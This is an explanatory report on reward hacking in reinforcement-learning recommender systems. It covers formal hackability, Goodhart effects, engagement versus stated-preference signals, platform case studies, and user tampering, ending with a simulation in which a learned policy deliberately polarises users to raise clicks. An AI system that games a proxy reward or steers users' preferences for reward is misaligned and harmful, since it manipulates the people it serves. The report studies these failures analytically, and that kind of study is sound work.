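# Reward hacking in reinforcement-learning personalisation systems, and reward shaping as a response

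## How personalisation is learned from rewards, and what counts as reward hacking

Many systems that pick a person's next video, news story, practice question or piece of advice use reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Training produces a policy, which is the rule for deciding what to show or advise given what the system knows about the user.

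The designer of a personalisation system wants to achieve some outcome, the true objective, such as an informed reader, a student who can do fractions, or an evening the viewer does not regret. Most of these outcomes cannot be measured at the moment of recommendation, so the designer trains the policy on a measurable substitute, the proxy reward. This is usually an engagement signal, which records what users do (clicks, watch time, likes, return visits), and sometimes a satisfaction signal, which records what users say about their experience, such as a survey rating. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true objective unchanged or worse. One response is reward shaping, in which the designer changes the training reward, for instance by adding a term or a penalty.

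### Recommendation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs its task expressed as a Markov decision process. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) give a clear example in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, where they express YouTube's recommendations in this form.

- The state is what the system knows about the user at a given moment. At YouTube a neural network compresses the user's history into a list of numbers.
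- The action is the item to show, out of millions.
- The transition is the change of state that follows. The user watches the video or ignores it, and the history is a little different next time.
- The reward is a number that reflects what the user did. A recommended video that the user does not click earns zero.
- The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a click five steps from now is worth 0.59 of a click now.
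- The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of showing item a to a user in state s.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π), which is the average over many users of the discounted sum of rewards.

Systems that advise people can also be described by a state, an action and a reward. In *Personalized Education with Ranking Alignment Recommendation* (2025), the state is a student's record of answers and a learning target, the action is the next question, and the reward depends on how much the student has learned by the end of the session. For a chat assistant, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the reply. The reward often comes from a reward model, a trained model whose prediction serves as the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard kind, which learns from people's choices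 between pairs of replies.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the policy cannot use any information the state leaves out. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for optimising whole sessions, builds the state from a fixed window of recent history. A longer window covers more of the user's past, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the window's length.

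Some systems leave out the transition. A contextual bandit picks an item based on information about the user, collects the reward and treats each visit as a separate problem, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. News sites and advertisers have used bandits for years.

The difference affects what a system learns. Suppose users click item A 30% of the times it appears and item B 20%. A bandit rewarded for clicks learns to show A. But if A's viewers do not come back, while enough of B's return the next day to add 0.2 clicks per showing, a system that plans ahead values B at 0.2 + 0.2γ, where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds A's 0.3 when γ is above 0.5. Planning favours B here only because B's benefit later appears as clicks. Planning also carries a risk, because a policy that counts future rewards can earn more by changing the user (user tampering). Real systems vary in how far ahead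 they look. Chen and colleagues wrote of maximising long-term satisfaction, but their reward summed activity over 4 to 10 hours.

### Learning from a log of past recommendations

A chess program can play itself millions of times, but a recommender has to make a recommendation to a real person to find out what reward it brings. Some teams build a simulated user, as in *RecoMind*. Chen and colleagues judged realistic simulation unworkable at YouTube and trained on data logged under earlier policies. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also trains its agent only on recorded sessions.

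A log carries the habits of the policy that produced it. Suppose the old policy showed item A 10% of the time and item B 90%. Out of 1,000 displays, the log then holds 100 of A with 30 clicks and 900 of B with 180 clicks. A learner that simply reinforces whatever got clicked finds six times as much encouragement for B, although users click A more readily. Chen and colleagues worked out where such a learner ends up: it shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its old display frequency. For A that is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and for B it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the new policy shows A one time in seven. (If the system then retrains on its own output, the odds of A grow by half each round, and A takes the majority of displays after six rounds.)

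Importance weighting removes the skew by multiplying each logged reward by the new policy's probability of showing that item, divided by the old policy's. If the new policy shows A 90% of the time, each click on A gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each click on B gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The estimate is then 30 × 9 + 180 × 1/9 = 290 clicks per 1,000 displays, which is exactly what the new policy would earn live (900 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.2). Using the weights only to estimate how a policy would perform is called off-policy evaluation. Using them in training updates steers the learner towards the policy that actually earns the most reward.

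The weighted estimate is noisy because thirty clicks now account for nearly all of it, and six more by luck would raise it from 290 to 344. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, but a cap introduces its own error. With a cap of 5, the estimate above falls to 170, below the 210 clicks that the old policy earned, so the new policy looks worse even though it would get more clicks. At YouTube, a fairly tight cap worked better. When Chen and colleagues raised it from about 20 to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. Sequences make the noise worse because the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 3 at each of five steps gives a weight of 243. To limit this, Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step and accepted a small bias.

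Reweighting also cannot help with items the old policy never showed, because they have no clicks to reweight. Chen and colleagues therefore gave 5% of users a policy that drew items partly at random, and trained on the resulting data. Watch time in that group rose by 0.07%.

Chen and colleagues first tested the correction in a simulation with ten items, with rewards from 1 to 10, and an old policy skewed towards the worst of them. The corrected learner found the best item, which by their formula the uncorrected learner shows less than 5% of the time. The live results were more modest. The share of suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos nearly tripled, but watch time did not change significantly. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which they took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. Their next change, a version of the correction for pages that show several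 videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. If more views meant more enjoyment in the first test, it is not obvious why fewer should be acceptable in the second.

### When a proxy is hackable

Importance weighting makes a system better at finding what the reward favours. Whether the reward favours the right thing is a separate matter, and the two items can show it. Suppose that one in ten of the people who click A get any good from it, while four in five of those who click B do. Per 1,000 displays:

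| Policy | Clicks | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 200 | 160 |
| Old policy (A 10%, B 90%) | 210 | 147 |
| Trained on the log without weights (A 14%, B 86%) | 214 | 141 |
| Trained on the log with weights (always A) | 300 | 30 |

A click reward always selects A. A better learning method therefore leaves users worse off, because the statistical flaw in the uncorrected learner had accidentally protected them.

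Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this situation a formal definition. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. If p is the share of displays that go to A, clicks per display are 0.2 + 0.1p and people helped per display are 0.16 − 0.13p. Every increase in p is such a change. (The wider sense of reward hacking given at the start also covers changes that raise clicks and do nothing for anyone, and a rival definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) asks whether a policy does worse than a chosen base policy.)

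Two kinds of proxy reward are safe in this sense. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so the system learns nothing from it. An equivalent reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies with some room to vary in every direction, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, so there is no third kind.

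The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of those frequencies weighted by the rewards, so policies with equal return lie on parallel planes. If two rewards rank policies differently, their planes tilt differently or their returns rise in opposite directions. Either way, moving in some direction raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A set of policies that extends in every direction around one of its members therefore includes a move of this kind. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help, because the smaller set also extends in every direction around some of its members.

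The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and policies that can vary continuously. Without that last condition, safe proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded for only two. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, the proxy is unhackable. If it can clean a room with some probability, the proxy becomes hackable. Always cleaning one rewarded room scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning that room half the time and the unrewarded room every time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

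Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof used without stating, which is that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line. With one state and two items, A and B, they do lie on a line because every policy is a mixture of A and B. In that case, any non-trivial reward that doesn't rank the mixtures as the true objective does is hackable.

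The theorem does not quite cover real recommenders, since YouTube's user states, for example, are continuous. But YouTube's policy assigns probabilities to items and sometimes samples from them, so the exception for a short fixed list of policies does not apply. It is therefore sensible for a designer to presume that any proxy can be hacked unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

Training may never find the harmful change of policy that makes a proxy hackable, and Skalse and colleagues are explicit that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They call their own definition arguably too strict, because a proxy fails it by misranking a single pair of policies, however obscure the pair and however small the loss. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

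### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the informal precursor to the idea of reward hacking. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's law also covers what happens during training, which the definition of hackability leaves out. Suppose the catalogue has eight more items, each of which is clicked in 5% of displays and helps 1% of viewers. A policy that shows all ten items equally gets 90 clicks per 1,000 displays and helps 27 people. As training drops the eight new items and splits the displays between A and B, clicks rise to 250 and the number of people helped rises to 95. Training then drops B, which raises clicks to 300 but reduces the number of people helped to 30. A designer who checked the reward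 against real outcomes halfway through would have concluded, on good evidence, that clicks were an excellent proxy.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common this rise and fall is. They generated small artificial environments (grids, trees, random transition tables), drew pairs of rewards at random, blended them to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and trained agents on the proxies with increasing pressure. Although nearly every such pair is hackable under the theorem, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in only 19.3% of the experiments. That figure can't be applied to recommenders, because it depends on how the proxies were made and click rewards aren't chosen at random. They also found the effect milder in short-sighted agents, which fits the worry about planning systems above, although short-sighted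 agents also miss B's returning viewers.

A proxy reward can stop tracking the goal for different reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant, and two of them are easy to picture in a recommender. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are only loosely correlated, so the items with the highest click rates rank there partly for reasons other than their value. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old correlation does not hold at all. Wang and colleagues describe this in chat assistants, where strong training leads to kinds of reply that the reward model saw little of, and surface features such as length or an authoritative tone come to dominate the score.

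In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails favouring the strong form. When choosing a reward, this suggests examining the few items with extraordinary click rates closely and worrying less about the average gap between clicks and value.

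### Whose objective counts

One could object that none of this is hacking if the platform's goal is engagement, since a policy that maximises engagement achieves that goal.

The objection is logically right, because the definition compares two rewards without specifying which should count as true. A platform's aims can also plausibly differ from its users'. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, take independent advice as their benchmark and list fifteen other objectives that can move a platform's recommendations away from it, including engagement and retention, sponsored placement, selling the platform's own products and generating advertising space. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Recommendation Power and Competition*, show that a firm may choose to recommend purchases that reduce total surplus, the combined gains of buyers and sellers. This harm is by design, since the firm's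 reward measures exactly what the firm wants.

The objection is a weaker defence of actual systems than it seems, though, because platforms rarely want clicks for their own sake. A one-step click reward can fail even a platform that wants only clicks. If B brings its viewers back tomorrow and A does not, then over two days B yields 400 clicks per 1,000 displays and A yields 300. Developers also often state a different goal. Chen and colleagues, for example, wrote that they wanted to maximise each user's long-term satisfaction. Watch time is a proxy for that goal and can fail as any other proxy can.

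The verdict on the switch from B to A depends, then, on the standard.

- For users it is a hack, with 130 fewer people helped per 1,000 displays.
- For a platform paid by the click it is a success, and for one that lives on returning visitors it may be a hack.
- Suppliers do not agree among themselves. The maker of A gains all the exposure and the maker of B loses it.
- For the public it depends on what the items are. If B is accurate health information, people who never use the platform may lose as well.

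*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) also considers the people an item is about, such as a community covered in a news story.

Outsiders often cannot tell which objective a system is optimising. Franck and Peitz point out that users and businesses on a platform usually cannot see whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid for it or because the platform favours its own offers. An auditor who finds users badly served may therefore be looking at a faulty proxy or at one that works as the firm intended. A more accurate reward helps users in the first case, but in the second it would serve the firm's aim more efficiently and leave users worse off.

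From here on, this report takes the true objective to be the user's long-term benefit, meaning whether what the system showed or advised left people better off, by measures that extend beyond the session. In KGI's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), an expert group proposes a similar standard, arguing for designs that optimise long-term user satisfaction, well-being and benefits to society. This report treats commercial aims as constraints on what the platform will adopt. It assesses effects on suppliers and the public separately, because a policy can serve users well and still treat suppliers unfairly.

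## Choosing the signal to reward: clicks, watch time and stated preferences

A designer who wants to serve users' long-term benefit has to decide which measurable signals will stand in for it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop at which 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute compared notes on this choice. Platforms rarely rely on one signal. Typically, models predict how likely a user is to click on an item, like it, comment on it and so on, and the system ranks items by a weighted sum:

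score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The full formula often has hundreds more terms. The weights act as the reward, so raising w₃ moves posts that attract comments up the feed.

Companies also use these signals outside the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the formula from the measures used to decide whether to launch a change (usually after one or two weeks of testing), the goals a team pursues for 6 to 12 months, and company-wide goals such as the number of daily users. A platform that "maximises engagement" may do so at only one of these levels. A signal too rare to rank individual posts can still help a company decide what to launch.

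### What users do

A click shows that a title and picture made someone curious. Clicks are a very dense signal, because every display produces a click or no click within seconds. But users click before seeing the item, so a policy trained on clicks learns to favour clickbait, meaning items that are worse than their titles suggest.

Facebook measured the effect by taking a randomly chosen group of users and removing some of the penalties that its ranking formula applied to low-quality items. The penalties on clickbait and on "ads farms" made the most difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years they were less active, so anyone who had stopped the test after a month would have wrongly concluded that users wanted the clickbait.

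In 2012 YouTube moved from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. The company reported that clicks fell at first, but that users came back more often in the long run.

Watch time is available for every video that someone starts, and it separates a viewer who leaves after five seconds from one who stays. Its best-known weakness is that it favours long items. If viewers watch an average of 6 minutes of a rambling 20-minute video and all of a 4-minute video that answers their question, the rambling video receives 50% more reward.

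Completion, the share of a video that the viewer watches, reverses the order, with 100% for the short video and 30% for the long one. It favours ten-second clips, which are easy to finish, and videos that hold back what the title promised until the end. Comparing each view with the typical watch time for videos of the same length removes most of the effect of length, but it still doesn't separate people who are enjoying a video from people who can't look away. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

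Likes, comments and shares are rarer and take more effort, and a small fraction of users often supplies most of them. Workshop participants generally found that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, mattered more for user retention.

But people also comment because they are angry. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in 2021 that Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. A 2020 analysis inside Facebook found that users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the platform allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

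A partial remedy is to look at who engages as well as how many people do. In another internal study from 2020, Facebook found that comments tended to be of much higher quality when they drew engagement from a politically mixed audience. This presumably works best with approving engagement, since a post that enrages the other side also draws replies from a mixed audience.

### What users say

"Not interested", "see less" and block buttons record an explicit refusal. On most platforms, a few per cent of users at most use these or other explicit controls, apart from the follow button. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

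Explicit negative feedback can be valuable even when users rarely give it. Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to train a model that predicts dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what the company called viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

Low use of a setting also does not show that few people care about it. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default.

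Organised groups can press these buttons to bury content they oppose. In response, some platforms cap the weight of such signals, and some have explored scoring how far to trust each user's reports. A policy can also exploit the reward if it is penalised only when users reject an item, because it can then do well by showing items that users don't like but don't bother to reject.

Surveys ask people directly about a single item ("Is this post worth your time?") or about their experience as a whole. Platforms show surveys to a small fraction of users, but typically choose those users at random, so the answers don't come mainly from people who often press buttons such as "like".

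Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the workshop reported significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". People rarely give less than a 4 on five-point scales, which may be why YouTube has used a scale with one unfavourable option ("not good") and four favourable ones, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also steer towards the answer it wants by choosing the question. According to former employees, Facebook chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

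Surveys can nevertheless improve a ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Users give real answers for almost none of the items they are shown, so the platform has to train a model to predict the rest. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in real answers. A policy trained on these predictions can exploit the model's errors as well as the survey's.

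### Why people can spend more time and get less from it

Engagement signals are a worry partly because people sometimes spend time on things they don't value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled this problem for a platform that has no commercial motives and cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

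The model splits each user into two decision-makers, and the user goes through items one at a time. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants.

- While System 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item its interest survives with probability q.
- Each item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
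- With probability p, an item tempts System 1, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
- If the item does not tempt System 1, System 2 decides whether to leave.

A session therefore has two phases. During the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. During the second the user has had enough but carries on for as long as System 1 is tempted. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the phases together gives:

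expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the first phase lasts 10 items and is worth 10 units. The totals are as follows.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
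| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The last row is there because System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and it takes the expected overstaying into account. Once the expected benefit drops below zero, the user quits "cold turkey". If a platform makes its content steadily more moreish, engagement rises until people leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, along this path, the value of p that maximises session length leaves the user with zero benefit.

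Now suppose the platform makes its content more interesting instead, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 with p at 0. Sessions grow from 10 items to 20, and the benefit also doubles. Raising p to just under 0.91 also produces sessions of nearly 20 items, but with almost no benefit. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a system. If it measures only session length, these two changes will look the same in its results.

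Tempting items are often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 at p = 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The benefit then peaks at 14.7 when p = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items, and falls to zero at p = 0.95, where they last nearly 30. Engagement is therefore a good proxy for benefit only up to the peak. After that, sessions keep getting longer while the benefit falls, which is the same pattern that appears under Goodhart's law.

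The model defines a person's real interest as System 2's judgement, which is questionable because an evening of idle viewing may be worth more than the viewer later admits. It also assumes that people can estimate the net benefit of a visit. Users who underestimate their own weakness would keep coming back even if the visits left them worse off, and engagement would then be an even worse guide to their interests. Kleinberg and colleagues do not say how large p is on any real platform, but they argue that a platform could learn more about its content by adding even small amounts of other data to its behavioural data.

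### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A platform can also keep rewarding behaviour but choose behaviour that looks more deliberate. In 2018, for example, Facebook reweighted its news feed away from passive viewing and towards what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments and exchanges between friends.

Internal documents that later became public, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, show modest results. In a 2018 test, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction with the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. According to a 2019 document, the effects were insignificant or barely significant for users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed people who mattered to them.

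With 100,000 respondents, a difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would normally be detectable, so the average effect on well-being was probably tiny. The effect on a minority could still have been larger. The comparison also misses effects shared by both groups. If publishers started writing angrier posts to suit the new weights, users in the comparison group saw those posts too.

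The results for politics and health look worse. According to leaked analyses reported by the Wall Street Journal, highly engaging posts on civic and health topics were of low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares, two of the signals it had given more weight in 2018, to rank political posts higher. The documents do not establish how much of the problem the 2018 change caused. BuzzFeed had already reported in 2016 that half of the most-engaged-with Facebook posts about that year's US election were misinformation.

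### Twitter's ranking against what users say they want

Platforms have a strong reason to keep ranking by engagement: it makes people use the product more. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter (now X) users wanted the tweets its engagement-based ranking chose for them. At about that time, the ranking was based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes.

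In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. A separate query collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order for the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see similar tweets. They also rated political tweets for ideological leaning and hostility towards the other side. Because both sets of tweets went to the same person, and the chronological set reflected whom that person chose to follow, the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking better than earlier studies that only linked hostile posts to high engagement.

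The table gives the differences between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
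| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users therefore slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices overall, but for politics they preferred chronological order. All of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. A chronological feed is still not an obvious remedy. In the 2020 experiment, it increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the platforms' normal rankings also included quality terms.

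Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to, and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. Compared with those in the engagement ranking, the tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile, and made readers happier.

However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side and about as many on the other. When people are asked what they want to see, they may choose views they agree with, and a policy trained on their answers would show them those views.

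This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one instead of one at random, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The drawback may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

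The stated-preference result is more tentative than the rest of the audit, because nobody used a feed ranked by stated preferences. The engagement ranking had already picked half of the tweets in the pool, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The simulation also used people's real answers about each tweet, whereas a live system would have to predict nearly all of them from the weak correlations described above. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their ratings cover only immediate reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last.

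### The European Commission's case against watch time

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The finding concerns the signal the feed uses to choose content. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, creating "rabbit holes" that can do harm when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Earlier in the same investigation, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) dealt with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

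According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the European Commission found that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over users' stated preferences to see less of certain content. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make the controls more accessible and test the algorithm regularly. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials said tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

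A weighted sum could easily produce that pattern. Suppose that each diet video a user watches to the end adds 1 to the score for similar videos, and that a tap on "not interested" subtracts 5. If the user taps, then lapses and watches six more diet videos to the end, the score is higher than it was before the tap. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the tap comes from System 2 and the lapses from System 1, and the formula counts both as evidence of what the user wants.

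Outsiders cannot yet check the Commission's evidence. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their concern was repetition. They are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

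In Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The company can examine the file, reply in writing and offer changes. A decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission had made no final decision when Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* reported on the case on 24 November 2026.

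An official also said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation that EU law requires. That figure may reflect the default setting rather than contentment with the personalised feed. At Meta, changing the default raised the share of users with hidden like counts from under 1% to 35%.

It is uncertain how much disabling viewing time would help. Facebook's test of predicted dislike supports giving explicit refusals more weight, but the test added a signal rather than removing one. If TikTok dropped viewing time, it would presumably also have to drop completion, which is viewing time divided by video length. The ranking would then depend more on likes, comments and shares, which favour provocative videos, unless TikTok also persuaded many more people to say what they want.

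The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, includes a milder rule that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The rule's effect would depend largely on how regulators interpret "solely", because even a ranking formula that gave survey answers a weight close to zero would not rely on engagement alone.

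## Testing whether the system gains by changing its users

Every signal discussed so far, from a click to a survey answer, depends on what the user wants at that moment. A policy can therefore raise the signal by choosing items that suit the user better, or by making the user easier to please. User tampering means changing users' opinions or preferences because the changed users yield more reward. It can arise in training just because certain items tend to be followed by more clicks, even if the designer doesn't intend to manipulate anyone and the policy doesn't represent opinions at all.

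### Why steering can pay

Suppose a neutral user clicks with probability 0.5 at every step. A provocative item gets a click with probability only 0.3, but it makes the user angrier, and an angry user clicks on angry items with probability 0.8 ever after. With discount factor γ, the two plans are worth:

leave the user alone: 0.5/(1 − γ)

steer the user: 0.3 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, leaving the user alone has a discounted return of 5 clicks, and steering has a return of 7.5. Steering gets 0.2 fewer clicks now and 0.3 more at every later step, so it has the higher return whenever γ is above 0.4.

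Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version. They consider a user whose preferences can switch irreversibly from one set to another. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, a policy that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

Planning can also discourage steering. Suppose 10% of angry users leave for good after each step. Steering is then worth only about 4.1 at γ = 0.9, so the policy does better by not steering. Steering breaks even when about 6% of angry users leave per step. A long horizon therefore protects users from influence that drives them away, but not from influence that keeps them coming back.

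The calculation does not depend on whether the change is bad for the user. The numbers could be the same, for example, for a slow first chess lesson that leads to a new hobby.

### A causal diagram and a simulated news feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. At each step t, the diagram contains the recommendation A, the recorded state S, the reward R and the user's actual interests θ, which the system never observes.

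They use two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why θ belongs in the diagram. Both have clicked on three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

Two routes lead from a recommendation to a reward:

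- A(t) → S(t+1) → R(t). The user responds to the item and the system collects the reward. This is what the designer intended.
- A(t) → θ(t+1) → S(t+2) → R(t+1). The item changes the user's interests, the new interests change the response to the next item, and that response earns a reward.

The policy has an instrumental control incentive over the user's interests because they lie on a path from its action to its reward. Tampering is "learnable" if the policy can also increase its reward by using that path. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy "exploits" tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. Without that effect, the provocative item would earn 0.3 and the alternative 0.5, so a policy that has learned to recommend the provocative item is exploiting tampering.

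This test is clear, but it needs a simulator, since nobody can switch off the effect of recommendations on real people. It also flags good influence, such as a maths tutor setting a dull exercise today so that the student will enjoy harder problems next week.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, drawn from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. Each of the five simulated users has a click probability for each source. For the "strong left" user, these are 0.4 for left-wing, 0.1 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the resulting probability capped at 0.75. This simplifies a finding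 by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The policy came from Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the basic version, without the neural network common in industry, because it provably converges to the best policy. It learned to treat left-wing users as follows:

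1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right reversed. The centrist user, whom the simulation made immune to polarisation, got items that matched their initial tastes. The system used the same strategies on four types of user that were not in the training data.

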